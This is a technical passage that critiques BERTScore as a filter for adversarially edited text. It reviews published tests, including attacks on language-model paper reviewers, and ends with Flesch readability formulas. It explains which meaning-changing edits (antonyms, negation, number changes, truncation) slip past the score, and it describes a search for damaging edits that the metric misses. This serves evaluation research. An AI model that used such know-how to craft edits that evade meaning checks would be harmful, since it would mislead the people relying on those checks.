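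Published scores are harder to interpret, because attacks often make more edits to longer texts. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) presents an attack that inserts words to trigger detectors of adversarial edits, and gives BERTScores on a scale of 0 to 100. Attacked reviews from IMDB, where texts average 215 words, score between 94 and 97. Those from SST-2, a set of film reviews averaging 20 words, score about 80. Rusert suggests that the SST-2 scores are lower because the texts are short.

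Other results in the same table contradict this explanation. Rotten Tomatoes reviews average 21 words, only one more than SST-2, yet their attacked versions score between 93 and 97, about the same as IMDB. News articles averaging 43 words score between 90 and 98, depending mainly on which detector the attack was trying to set off. The SST-2 scores also barely vary, staying between 79.5 and 80 for every combination of classifier and detector. With the usual English settings, even unrelated sentences score about 83, so a score of 80 is strange for a review with a few added words. The SST-2 run may have used different settings or compared some texts with the wrong originals, but the published figures are not enough to tell whether it did. They also do not confirm the effect of length, which follows from the formula only when the number of edits stays the same.

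The usual models accept at most 510 tokens of text, and the standard software cuts off the rest, according to its documentation, *bert-score 0.3.13* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2023). An edit near the end of a long article can therefore have no effect on BERTScore.

One way to reduce dilution is to score only the sentences that changed. *Breaking the Reviewer*, which attacks language models that review scientific papers, does this by pairing each changed sentence with its original. The resulting averages reflect the edits better than a whole-paper score would, but they are not comparable with whole-text scores from other studies.

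### Why unrelated sentences score 0.83

Unrelated sentences typically score far above 0, even though cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1. In *Different hug_trans version cause different BertScore*, a 2023 thread on the software's GitHub page, the user dzf0023 asked why "aaaaaa" and "hello there" scored about 0.8. Felix Wu, one of the metric's creators, replied that this was reasonable, since two random sentences score about 0.83 with the default English model.

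Zhang and colleagues suggest that the geometry of the embeddings may explain why scores are high. If all of a model's embeddings share a large component, any two of them point in roughly the same direction. For example, the lists (10, 1) and (10, −1) have opposite second entries, but their cosine similarity is 0.98 because the first entry dominates both. The matching step raises scores further because it keeps only the highest similarity for each token. Almost any two English sentences also share words such as "the" and "is", which raises scores too.

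As a result, scores fall in a narrow range. With RoBERTa-large, the default model for English, they are often between 0.85 and 0.95, according to Zhang, Kishore and Wu in *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note published with the software. For example, in *Breaking the Reviewer*, BERTScore did not distinguish pairs of human reviews of the same scientific paper from pairs about different papers. Pairs about the same paper averaged 0.840, and pairs about different papers averaged 0.847. ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, separated the two groups clearly, at 0.41 and 0.22. A possible explanation, suggested in the study, is that BERTScore picks up the standard language that reviewers use.

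To make the numbers easier to read, the creators of BERTScore offer baseline rescaling. They paired random sentences from large collections of text, at least half a million pairs for each language, and took the average score as the baseline, *b*. The rescaled score is

(F − *b*) / (1 − *b*),

where F is the raw F1. A typical random pair now scores about 0, and identical texts still score 1. Recall and precision have baselines of their own.

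In an example from the software's documentation, the same texts have an F1 of 0.9593 before rescaling and 0.7590 after, which implies a baseline *b* of 0.831 for the default English model. This agrees with Wu's 0.83. With this baseline, the invented scores of 0.958 for S1 and S3 become about 0.75, while the 0.88 for S2 becomes 0.29. The pair "aaaaaa" and "hello there" goes from 0.81 to −0.13, which is slightly worse than random.

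Rescaling changes the scores but not the order of the texts. S1 still scores higher than S2, and the correlation with human ratings stays the same. Rescaling also makes it easier to see that raw scores fall in a narrow range. A raw score of 0.88, which can look like strong agreement, is less than a third of the way from the score of a random pair to that of an identical pair.

### Scores from different settings

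A BERTScore is hard to interpret without knowing the settings used to compute it. Language models process text in a series of layers, each producing its own embeddings, and the software uses the embeddings from one layer. It uses layer 17 of 24 for RoBERTa-large and layer 9 of 12 for the smaller BERT-base. Zhang and colleagues chose these layers because the resulting scores agreed best with human ratings of translations. Changing the layer changes both the scores and the baseline.

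The choice of model can matter even more. Zhang and colleagues report raw scores of 0.867 for an English-to-German translation system and 0.943 for a German-to-English one. They scored the German with a multilingual model, whose baseline is about 0.61, and the English with RoBERTa-large, whose baseline is about 0.83. After rescaling, the systems score 0.656 and 0.664, so nearly all of the gap came from the difference in baselines. Rescaling puts random pairs at about 0 on average and identical pairs at 1 for each model, but two models can still score the same typo or synonym differently.

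Thresholds depend just as much on whether scores are rescaled. With the default English model, a raw threshold of 0.97 equals a rescaled threshold of 0.82. Applying 0.97 to rescaled scores would require a raw score of about 0.995, which few edits to a short sentence could reach.

Two researchers can use different BERTScore settings without noticing. The standard software supports about 130 models and rescales scores only if the user asks. Its documentation recommends DeBERTa-xlarge-MNLI for the best agreement with human ratings, but the default is RoBERTa-large. An independent version of the program, *Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score*, uses ModernBERT-base by default and stores separate baselines for different models. Hugging Face, a company whose software library includes the metric, warns that BERTScore's agreement with human judgment depends on the model and the language pair.

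BERTScore results can also change with software versions. According to release notes republished by PyUp, a site that tracks software packages, a supporting library changed how it handled the space before a text's first word, which reduced the metric's correlation with human ratings until the developers fixed it. In the GitHub thread, dzf0023 also reported a score of 0.24 for "aaaaaa" and "hello there" on another installation, where identical texts did not score 1. Wu could not reproduce this and suspected a bug in some other library. Scoring a text against itself is a quick way to catch such faults.

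Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to publish the settings code that the program prints with each result, which records the model, the layer, the software versions, and whether idf weights and rescaling were used. They also recommend removing repeated spaces before scoring, because RoBERTa's tokenizer turns them into extra tokens. This is a problem for tests of layout edits such as doubled spaces, because removing the spaces undoes the edit, while keeping them lowers the score for a change readers barely notice.

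### What the original tests showed

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 systems, 351 for translation and 12 for image captioning. They compared its scores with human ratings in two ways. A system-level comparison averages the scores of each program's translations and checks whether better programs get higher averages. A segment-level comparison uses the scores of individual translations, usually single sentences.

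The table shows results for translation into English in the 2018 round of WMT, a yearly evaluation of translation systems. The system-level figures are Pearson correlations, which reach 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a straight line. The segment-level figures are Kendall correlations, which measure how often the metric and the human raters put two translations in the same order.

| Translated from | System level: BLEU | System level: BERTScore | Segment level: BLEU | Segment level: BERTScore |
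|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.233 | 0.404 |
| German | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.415 | 0.550 |
| Estonian | 0.986 | 0.990 | 0.285 | 0.397 |
| Finnish | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.154 | 0.296 |
| Russian | 0.979 | 0.990 | 0.228 | 0.353 |
| Turkish | 0.657 | 0.499 | 0.145 | 0.292 |
| Chinese | 0.978 | 0.988 | 0.178 | 0.264 |

BERTScore did better than BLEU everywhere except in the system-level result for Turkish, which rests on only five programs. Averaging over thousands of sentences cancels out most of the errors, so BERTScore is good at ranking whole programs, but it is much weaker on single sentences. Ignoring ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.264 means that BERTScore ordered about 63% of pairs the same way the raters did, and 0.550 means about 78%. Guessing would give 50%. These segment-level figures are the relevant ones for a researcher who uses a threshold to accept or reject each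 attacked text, because each decision depends on the score for that one text.

The three scores differed widely in how well they matched human judgments of image captions. Recall correlated at 0.89 with the share of captions that people rated at least as good as human ones, but F1 correlated at only 0.32, and precision had a slightly negative correlation. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that no single configuration is best for every task.

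A smaller test in the BERTScore paper comes closer to measuring meaning preservation. It used shortened texts that people had rated separately for meaning and grammar. F1 had a correlation of 0.58 with the meaning ratings, which accounts for about a third of their variation. BERTScore recall did better, at 0.64, and BLEU did worse, at 0.46. F1 also had a correlation of 0.41 with the grammar ratings, so a low score may reflect clumsy language as well as lost content.

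BERTScore needs no human ratings for training, and its multilingual model covers 104 languages. Zhang and colleagues scored about 190 text pairs per second on a single graphics card. At that rate, 10,000 attacked texts would take less than a minute.

### The PAWS test

Zhang and colleagues also tested BERTScore on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but do not always mean the same thing. Its makers produced many of the pairs by swapping words, turning "Flights from New York to Florida" into "Flights from Florida to New York", for example. PAWS is closer to the problem of adversarial edits than translation is, because the two texts in a pair look alike whether or not the meaning has changed.

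The measure here is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with different meanings. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The test also included ordinary question pairs from the website Quora, where the non-matching questions are related but not deliberately confusing.

| Method | AUC on Quora pairs | AUC on PAWS |
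|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| METEOR | 0.755 | 0.532 |
| CharacTER | 0.698 | 0.650 |
| BERTScore (F1) | 0.761 | 0.685 |
| BERTScore (F1 with idf weights) | 0.777 | 0.693 |
| BERT trained on Quora pairs | 0.963 | 0.351 |
| BERT trained on Quora and PAWS pairs | – | 0.831 |

BERTScore held up better than the other untrained metrics, which Zhang and colleagues present as evidence of robustness. The comparison is fair, but an AUC of 0.685 means that a pair with different meanings outscores a pair with the same meaning about 31% of the time. Any threshold used to separate the two groups will therefore misclassify many pairs.

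A BERT model trained only on Quora pairs did worse than guessing on PAWS, presumably because it had learned that shared words signal shared meaning. After training on PAWS examples, it reached 0.831. The embeddings therefore help a model detect swapped words if it has been trained on such examples, but the averaging in BERTScore makes poor use of that information.

PAWS was also a limited test of BERTScore. Zhang and colleagues used 667 of its examples, which were built from Quora questions and not selected for high BERTScores. An attack that tries many edits and keeps those that pass a BERTScore threshold is a harder test.

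None of these experiments compared original texts with attacked versions. Translations and captions vary widely in quality, so a metric can correlate well with human judgments by separating the terrible ones from the excellent ones. Most attacked texts are nearly identical to their originals, so they score near the top of the scale, where a metric has to distinguish a harmless synonym from a damaging one. The experiments also did not establish a score above which people agree that two texts mean the same thing. Zhang and colleagues never proposed one, and their examples include mistranslated facts that got high scores.

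### How attack papers read the score

Papers on adversarial edits often treat a high BERTScore as proof that the meaning is preserved. *Breaking the Reviewer* reports average BERTScores for five attacks on scientific papers. Two of them make small changes to characters, and the paper describes their scores, which are above 0.97, as "near-perfect semantic preservation". That conclusion is plausible for these two attacks, mainly because readers can understand words with typos. The scores alone don't justify it, since two attacks that replace whole words scored even higher.

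| Attack | Type of edit | Average BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Words | 0.989 |
| BERT-Attack | Words | 0.983 |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 0.982 |
| PuncAttack | Characters | 0.975 |
| StyleAdv | Whole sentences | 0.856 |

The study's example of BERT-Attack changes "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery", which means the opposite. An average of 0.983 can easily include edits like this. To use invented numbers again, if one word in a 20-token sentence is replaced, the new word matches the old one at 0.90, and the other 19 tokens match at 0.985, then the sentence scores 0.981, whether the new word is a synonym or an antonym.

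StyleAdv, which rewrites sentences in the style of the Bible, gets a score of 0.856, which the study describes as still showing "reasonable semantic alignment". If this is a raw score from the default English model, as its size suggests, it is only about 15% of the way from the score of a random pair to that of an identical pair. Such a low score does not show that the rewrites lost the meaning, because a faithful paraphrase can also score low, as S2 did in the worked example. Someone would have to read the rewrites to find out whether they kept the meaning.

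## Which changes of meaning BERTScore misses, and which harmless edits it penalises

BERTScore sometimes gives a high score to an adversarial edit that changes the meaning, or a low score to one that preserves it. Most of these errors can be traced to how BERTScore splits the text into tokens, produces the embeddings, matches each token to its closest counterpart, or averages the matches.

| Error | Edit | Example | Step mainly responsible |
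|---|---|---|---|
| Missed change | Negation | "The drug is safe" → "The drug is not safe" | Averaging: "not" is one token among many |
| Missed change | Antonym | "a great film" → "a terrible film" | Embeddings: opposites occur in similar contexts |
| Missed change | Number | "a 2% increase" → "a 20% increase" | Tokens and embeddings: they represent size poorly |
| Missed change | Swapped roles | "Anna sued Ben" → "Ben sued Anna" | Matching: it ignores position |
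| Missed change | Switched pronoun | "He signed it" → "She signed it" | Embeddings: pronouns occur in similar contexts |
| Missed change | Truncation | "safe for children with a prescription" → "safe for children" | Averaging: precision leaves out deleted words |
| False alarm | Misspelling | "agreement" → "agrrement" | Tokens: the word splits into rare pieces |
| False alarm | Equivalent quantity | "5ft 11in" → "1.80 metres" | Embeddings: they don't convert units |
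| False alarm | Free paraphrase | "safe for children" → "harmless for pediatric patients" | Matching: many tokens have no close counterpart |

The steps interact, so the last column gives only the main cause of each error. How serious an error looks also depends on the test.

### Does the score fall at all?

The simplest test is to damage a good text on purpose and check whether its score drops. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this for BERTScore and other metrics in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. They scored one human translation of a text against another, then added one type of error to the first, such as negated sentences or missing prepositions, and scored it again. A metric failed if the damaged translations scored no worse on average than the intact ones. The researchers also increased the damage in steps and expected the average score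 to keep falling.

They designed 18 tests of this kind, ten for fluency and eight for consistency. For translation they used 1,000 German–English pairs from WMT and 100 passages from TED talks. For summarisation they used 100 news articles, each with its published summary and ten others that people had written.

BERTScore passed most of the tests, including negation and swapped names, though He and colleagues could try swapped names only on the news summaries. BERTScore can therefore detect negation to some extent. It failed on truncation and, in its recall version, on a test that submits the whole source article as its own summary. The standard for passing is lenient, however. A metric whose average fell from 0.960 to 0.958 would pass, yet a researcher with a threshold of 0.95 would accept both sets of texts.

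Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, tested whether a wrong translation scores lower than a correct one that is worded differently from the reference. They used German sentences that each contain a particular difficulty, with two correct English translations and one or two wrong ones. One correct translation served as the reference, and BERTScore succeeded if the other correct translation scored higher than every wrong one.

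| Difficulty in the sentence | BERTScore succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | 100.0 |
| Multi-word phrases | 100.0 |
| Names and terminology | 85.7 |
| Long-distance dependencies and questions | 82.4 |
| Coordination and ellipsis | 80.0 |
| Subordinate clauses | 75.0 |
| Verb tense, aspect and mood | 73.6 |
| Agreement (other than verbs) | 60.0 |
| Composition, such as phrasal verbs | 60.0 |
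| Function words | 42.9 |
| Punctuation | 40.0 |
| Average | 75.5 |

In 71% of the examples, the correct translation had to score higher than two wrong ones, so random scores would succeed only about 38% of the time. BERTScore did about that well on function words and punctuation. BLEU's average of 36.2% was also close to chance. The dataset was small, and some categories had only a handful of examples, so the individual percentages are rough.

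BERTScore did best where a mistake produces an obviously different content word. If a translator picks the wrong sense of an ambiguous word, "bench" might become "bank", which matches nothing in the reference. Mistakes in function words are subtler. In one example, the reference is "You're crazy, aren't you?", a second correct translation ends in "right?", and the wrong one reads "You're crazy, or?" The wrong version is clumsy but not misleading, so when BERTScore fails on function words, it has not always missed a change of meaning. The perfect scores also do not carry over to adversarial edits, because many attacks use replacement words chosen to suit the context.

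### Negation and opposites

As the worked example showed, "not" can lower the score substantially only if it changes the embeddings of the words around it. Hanna and Bojar cite earlier studies in which BERT handled negation poorly, but caution that the effect on BERTScore, which uses the model differently, is hard to predict.

Antonyms are a separate problem, because replacing a word with its opposite keeps the sentence the same length and the new word fits the context. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), a study of translation errors that distort the sentiment of a text, notes that words such as "great" and "terrible" appear in similar contexts and so have similar embeddings. It found that BERTScore did not adequately reflect a change of one word to its opposite, although nonsense translations scored far lower than the rest. Attacks such as BAE choose replacements that suit the context, so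 they tend to produce the edits that BERTScore is worst at detecting.

Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, studied reversed claims in longer texts using 81 medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. They gave language models the abstracts of those earlier studies, asked for an overall conclusion, and scored it against the published one. In another condition, they first negated the factual claims in all the abstracts. The models wrote coherent but false conclusions without flagging the negated claims. A panel of three language-model judges also rated every conclusion from 0 to 5.

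| Model that wrote the conclusion | BERTScore, sound evidence | BERTScore, negated evidence | Judges, sound evidence | Judges, negated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 0.855 | 0.845 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| O4 Mini | 0.835 | 0.840 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.843 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.840 | 2.58 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.840 | 0.845 | 2.72 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 0.840 | 0.845 | 2.56 | 1.00 |
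| Qwen3 8B DeepSeek | 0.840 | 0.842 | 2.55 | 1.17 |

For five of the seven models, the false conclusions had slightly higher BERTScores than the sound ones, but the differences were smaller than the standard errors. BERTScore therefore does not seem to distinguish the two groups, although the judges did so easily.

The BERTScores for sound conclusions are also low. If these are raw scores from the default English model, 0.84 is barely above the 0.83 that two random sentences get. The models wrote freely, so even a sound conclusion shared little exact wording with the published one, and the score may have reflected little more than that both were medical prose. The experiment is therefore good evidence about full rewrites, but it does not show how far the score drops when someone inserts one "not" into an otherwise identical text.

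### Numbers

In an example from *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), changing "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" to a 20% increase matters a great deal in finance, but the two sentences still have a BERTScore of 0.97.

To test this, they collected 9,227 sentences containing numbers from social media, financial news and company filings. Each edit changed only one number in a sentence. Some changes were random increases and decreases of different sizes. Others followed rules, such as moving a date, adding a decimal place or turning 1,000 into 10,000. GPT-4o-mini then screened out implausible results such as impossible dates.

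The researchers tested in three ways whether larger changes led to lower scores. First, they compared the scores for the smallest and largest changes to the same sentence. Second, they used a Kendall correlation to check whether scores fell as the changes grew, across all the changes to a sentence. Third, they took two different sentences, each with one changed number, and checked whether the sentence with the smaller change scored higher.

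| Test | BERT, random changes | BERT, rule-based changes | FinBERT, random changes | FinBERT, rule-based changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest against largest change, same sentence (% correct) | 92.1 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 84.3 |
| Ranking of all changes, same sentence (correlation) | 0.541 | 0.342 | 0.534 | 0.358 |
| Two different sentences (% correct) | 67.3 | 48.2 | 67.7 | 48.6 |

The paper's conclusion highlights "near-random performance (49% accuracy)", but this figure applies only to comparisons between rule-based changes in two different sentences. When both changes were to the same sentence, BERTScore usually gave the larger one the lower score, so the embeddings contain some information about the size of a change.

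The answer key behind the 49% also has problems. It ranks changes by absolute difference, so going from 1,000 to 1,100 counts as a bigger change than going from 5 to 50, although most readers would say the opposite. Huang and colleagues also define the value of both "15%" and "15M" as 15, without the unit. One of their rules rewrites "110 million" as "0.11 billion", which is the same amount. If they applied their definition literally, this edit counts as a fall from 110 to 0.11, and a high BERTScore would be marked as an error even though it is correct.

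For adversarial edits, the scores themselves matter more than the accuracy figures, because a metric can rank 2% and 20% correctly and still score both above the threshold. The paper compares three versions of one sentence. "Revenue increased by 3.56%" and "Revenue increased by 4%" score 0.9639, while the 4% version and a 40% version score higher, at 0.9764. The tokenizer splits 3.56 into "3", "." and "56", so the first pair differs by several tokens. It keeps 4 and 40 whole, so the second pair differs by one. In this example, the score depends more on how the numbers are written than on their size.

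Huang and colleagues suggest that 4 matches 40 because they share a digit. This is doubtful because 40 is a single token in their own breakdown, so the model does not receive a separate 4. A more likely reason is that both numbers appear in similar sentences, as "great" and "terrible" do.

BERTScore's insensitivity to numbers also makes it penalise harmless edits. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 560 German-to-English translations and found that BERTScore had difficulty with factual errors and did not match "5ft 11in" with "1.80 metres", although the two heights are the same.

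### Swapped roles, pronouns and a search for invisible edits

When "Anna sued Ben" becomes "Ben sued Anna", all three words still appear in the other text, so only the slight change in their embeddings can lower the score. The PAWS results in the previous section suggest that this change helps BERTScore detect such swaps, but not reliably.

Tests like these only cover errors that a researcher has thought of, so He et al. also wrote a program to search for damaging edits that BERTScore misses. It starts from a correct human translation and tries deleting each token or replacing it with one of up to 16 others. These are a masked language model's eight best suggestions for the gap and the eight tokens with the closest embeddings. The program makes the edit that leaves BERTScore highest, then repeats until the text has changed by a set amount. It scores the edited translation against the unedited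 one, just as researchers score an attacked text against its original.

As the edits accumulated, several other metrics fell sharply, while BERTScore fell only slightly. He and colleagues give these examples:

| Edit | Change in BERTScore |
|---|---|
| "a 44 year old female car driver" → "an 44 year old…" | +0.37% |
| "seven coworkers" → "eight coworkers" | +0.28% |
| "This is waiting on a decision" → "These is waiting…" | +0.52% |
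| "He thinks that it makes sense" → "They thinks…" | +0.17% |

The percentages are probably based on a comparison with the second human translation, because the scores went up. A comparison with the unedited translation could not show an increase, since an exact copy already has the maximum score.

Only the change from seven to eight clearly alters a fact. "They" for "He" might mislead a reader about who is meant, and the other two are just bad grammar. He et al. report that the most common types were articles, numbers (including dates and times) and pronouns.

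They then turned the patterns into general rules, such as switching pronouns, and applied them to the whole dataset. This did not work, because BERTScore missed the edits only in some sentences. BERTScore may therefore penalise switched pronouns on average but still miss them in some sentences, and an attacker who can try many edits needs only those sentences.

### Missing and added text

In the stress tests, BERTScore failed most clearly on truncation. As He and colleagues cut more words from the end of news summaries, recall fell, as it should, but precision rose enough to offset this, so F1 did not fall. They suspect that different summaries of an article tend to agree in their opening words and diverge later, so cutting the end would remove the words that matched worst.

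BERTScore passed the same test on the WMT sentences. The two human translations were very similar, so a missing ending was easier to detect. Adversarially edited text is usually more like this case than like the news summaries, because it is mostly a copy of the original.

Because BERTScore averages over words, a serious omission can have little effect on F1. Suppose an edit shortens "The drug is safe for children if a doctor adjusts the dose" to "The drug is safe for children". If the six remaining words match at 0.97 and the best matches for the six deleted words average 0.80, precision is 0.970, recall is 0.885 and F1 is 0.926. Losing the condition lowers recall much more than F1 and doesn't lower precision.

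He et al. recommend reporting precision, recall and F1 together or giving recall more weight. Recall alone, however, would miss added content. When they submitted the entire news article instead of a summary, recall rose from 0.266 to 0.332, because a long text contains a match for almost everything in the reference. Precision fell from 0.181 to −0.177 and F1 from 0.223 to 0.065. An attacker can likewise add a false sentence to a text with little effect on recall. A researcher who wants to catch both omissions and additions needs a separate threshold for each score.

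### Misspellings

A typo that makes the tokenizer split a word into rare pieces can lower BERTScore more than a change of meaning does. Suppose "safe" in the six-word S0 becomes "sfae", which the tokenizer splits into two pieces. If "safe" and both pieces have best matches of 0.75, and the other five words have best matches of 0.97, F1 is 0.920. S1, which reverses the advice, scored higher, at 0.958, with the invented numbers used earlier.

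Vu, Moosavi and Eger (2022), in *Layer or Representation Space*, measured how much such noise disrupts BERTScore. They took human-rated translations from seven languages into English and corrupted the reference translations in five ways, including inserting symbols into words, removing vowels, and adding typing errors such as "No3 they have come to xn agrrement". Then they checked whether BERTScore still ranked the translations as people had.

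The table gives results for the attack that has a 30% chance of replacing each letter with a similar-looking symbol. The other attacks followed the same pattern. ByT5 is a language model that processes text as characters or bytes instead of word pieces.

| Source of the embeddings | Correlation with human ratings, clean text | Correlation, corrupted text |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, usual layer | 0.318 | 0.033 |
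| BERT-base, first layer | 0.284 | 0.174 |
| ByT5-small, first layer (its usual one) | 0.290 | 0.264 |
| ByT5-large, usual layer | 0.319 | 0.036 |
| ByT5-large, first layer | 0.285 | 0.262 |

With its usual settings, BERTScore became almost useless on corrupted text. ByT5-large processes characters, but at its usual layer, the thirtieth, its performance still fell nearly as far as BERT-base's. Vu and colleagues suggest that the noise spreads and builds up through the layers. Using the first layer avoids this but slightly lowers the correlation on clean text.

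The first layer may be a poor choice for other kinds of edit. Its embeddings contain little information about the surrounding words, so if two names swapped places, each would probably still match its original almost perfectly. Settings chosen to tolerate typos could therefore make BERTScore worse at detecting swapped roles, though Vu and colleagues did not test this.

A typical attack also changes far fewer than a third of the letters. The two character-level attacks in *Breaking the Reviewer* had average BERTScores above 0.97. A false alarm is most likely when a short text contains several misspellings.

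### Near copies and free paraphrases

Hanna and Bojar also ran an experiment that sets BERTScore's harshness towards paraphrases directly against its leniency towards small errors.

The test used faulty machine translations of German sentences. Each sentence also had two correct translations, one that a person had made by correcting the machine's output and one that a translator had written independently. In the easy version, the independent translation was the reference, and the corrected output had to score higher than the faulty output. In the hard version, the corrected output was the reference, and the independent translation had to score higher than the faulty output, even though the faulty output shared most of its words with the reference and the independent translation used different ones.

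For example, in one reference, women "who are branded as witches usually have some common social features". The faulty output leaves out "who" and "have", while the independent translation uses the phrase "several common characteristics".

| Error in the machine translation | Correct translation won, easy version (%) | Correct translation won, hard version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Word order | 97.0 | 44.4 |
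| Untranslated word | 100.0 | 72.7 |
| Wrong word | 98.2 | 46.2 |
| Wrong inflection | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| Wrong derivation | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| Missing word | 97.0 | 46.3 |
| Contraction | 100.0 | 50.0 |

In the hard version, BERTScore did no better than chance except when the machine translation had left a word in German. BLEU did even worse, with accuracies below 13% in every category. Adversarial edits are much closer to this version, because the attacked text is made from the original, just as the corrected translation was made from the faulty one. This gives a damaging word swap a large scoring advantage over a faithful paraphrase. The BERTScore result is real evidence for the pattern in the invented scores for S1 and S2.

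A third experiment used essays by non-native English speakers and corrections from 11 annotators. Hanna and Bojar left a chosen number of errors in each sentence, corrected the rest, and scored the result against another annotator's full correction. With one grammatical error left, the average rescaled score was 0.841, only 0.009 lower than the 0.850 for the same sentences with no errors.

They also conclude that BERTScore gives worse sentences lower scores, since the average fell to 0.812 for sentences with five errors left. The published averages don't support this well, because sentences with at least five errors are a different and harder group. Their fully corrected versions averaged only 0.821, a difference of 0.009, which is the same as for a single error.

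Sentences with five grammatical errors still scored far above the pairs of correct translations in the previous experiment, which averaged 0.587 after rescaling. The datasets differ, so the gap is not an exact measure, but it is large. Hanna and Bojar reasonably attribute it to style, because two edits of one sentence resemble each other more than two independent translations do. A researcher who uses one threshold for both word swaps and rewrites will therefore accept too many bad swaps or reject too many good rewrites.

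### Ranking systems and certifying pairs

BERTScore's creators designed it to compare translation and captioning systems over many texts, and these failures are only weak evidence that it does that badly. He et al. say that their results complement the high correlations with human ratings and should not discourage people from using such metrics. They note that BLEU passed all their translation tests, yet it correlates less well with human ratings than these metrics do. Hanna and Bojar found BERTScore more accurate than BLEU in every test, and they think it is better suited to comparing very different systems than similar ones.

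This supports BERTScore as a metric but not as a filter for adversarial edits. Such a filter has to score individual pairs of nearly identical texts, and Hanna and Bojar found BERTScore weakest on such pairs.

Averaging BERTScore over many attacked texts doesn't solve the problem either. Averaging cancels errors only when they are as likely to be too high as too low. If an attack favours antonyms, BERTScore will be too high for most of its edits, and a larger sample will only estimate the inflated average more precisely. The results from Ha and colleagues are averages, and they still don't separate sound conclusions from false ones.

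If a researcher reruns the same attack on the same texts but allows more word changes, a fall in average BERTScore is a sign of more damage. The stress tests support this use, because BERTScore usually fell as the amount of one type of error increased. However, an attack with an average of 0.98 does not necessarily preserve meaning better than a different kind of attack with an average of 0.90.

### What a stronger model can fix

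BERTScore works with many language models, so a better one might avoid some of these failures, but there is little recent evidence on this. Huang and colleagues compared a general BERT model with FinBERT, which had further training on 1.8 million financial documents, and the results differed by less than two percentage points. More text from the right field evidently does not teach a model of this kind to represent quantities. Huang and colleagues did not try a larger model, and Ha and colleagues did not compare models for computing BERTScore.

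A model that does well on ordinary translations is not necessarily the best one for attacked text. In older tests by Vu and colleagues, BERT-large agreed with human ratings on clean translations slightly better than any other model they tried, but its agreement dropped considerably once the text contained noise.

Better embeddings should help most with false alarms. A model that gives "harmless" and "safe" more similar embeddings will raise the score of a faithful paraphrase, and one that handles characters well can do the same for a typo. Detection of antonyms and swapped roles could also improve if the embeddings separate opposites and encode who did what.

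Averaging over tokens limits how much a better model can improve BERTScore's detection of negation. Suppose a new model is highly sensitive to "not", so that "safe" in S0 matches "safe" in S1 at only 0.70 instead of 0.97. With the other invented numbers unchanged, F1 for S1 falls from 0.958 to 0.916, still above the 0.88 for the harmless paraphrase S2. In a 200-token leaflet, the added "not" and the weaker match for "safe" would together lower F1 by about 0.002. A better model is similarly limited in detecting truncation, because precision leaves out deleted words whatever model produces the embeddings.

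Some of these problems are easier to fix with a separate check than within BERTScore. One remedy Huang and colleagues propose is to combine embeddings with an explicit comparison of numbers. A simple program could list the numbers in both texts and send the pair to a human reader if they differ. It would catch the change from 2% to 20% in a text of any length, but it would also flag "5ft 11in" and "1.80 metres" unless it could convert units.

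## What readability indices measure

Flesch Reading Ease combines an English text's average sentence length with its average number of syllables per word:

Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Higher scores mean easier text. The maximum is 121.22, which a text reaches only if every sentence is a single one-syllable word, as in "Go. See. Stop." There is no minimum, and one long sentence about sharks in *Moby-Dick* scores about −147. Most ordinary prose falls between 0 and 100. Scores from 60 to 70 count as plain English. *Time* magazine scores about 52, and the *Harvard Law Review* scores in the low 30s.

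### Where the formulas came from

Rudolf Flesch, an advocate of plain English, published the formula in *A new readability yardstick* (1948). Some other readability formulas relied on word lists. Flesch recalls in *How to Write Plain English* that he "got nowhere" when he tried to apply them to adult reading matter, and he used word length instead.

Although Flesch had adult readers in mind, he based the weights in his formula on children's test results. Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, trace the weights to a standard reading test for American pupils in grades 3 to 7, which had 376 passages with eight questions on each. Flesch fitted the formula to predict the grade of the children who could answer at least 75% of the questions on a passage.

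The Flesch-Kincaid grade level uses the same two averages with different weights:

Grade level = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The Flesch-Kincaid grade level corresponds to an American school grade, so a lower score means easier text, unlike in Reading Ease. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) developed it for the US Navy in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*. They tested 531 Navy personnel on 18 passages from training manuals. The grade level gives sentence length nearly three times as much weight, relative to syllables, as Reading Ease does.

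Tanprasert and Kauchak point out that people wrote all the passages used to develop both formulas, and that the developers could assume the writing was mostly free of errors. Neither assumption is safe for machine output or for text edited by an attack.

### Scores for the test sentences

For S0, "The drug is safe for children", the calculation is

206.835 − 1.015 × 6 − 84.6 × (7/6) = 102.0.

| | Sentence | Words | Syllables | Reading Ease | Grade level |
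|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | The drug is safe for children. | 6 | 7 | 102.0 | 0.5 |
| S1 | The drug is not safe for children. | 7 | 8 | 103.0 | 0.6 |
| S2 | The medication is harmless for pediatric patients. | 7 | 15 | 18.4 | 12.4 |
| S3 | The drug are safe for children. | 6 | 7 | 102.0 | 0.5 |

Reversing the safety advice (S1) changes Reading Ease by 1 point, and the grammatical error (S3) doesn't change it. The paraphrase (S2), which keeps the meaning, lowers it by about 84 points, mostly because "medication" and "pediatric" have four syllables each.

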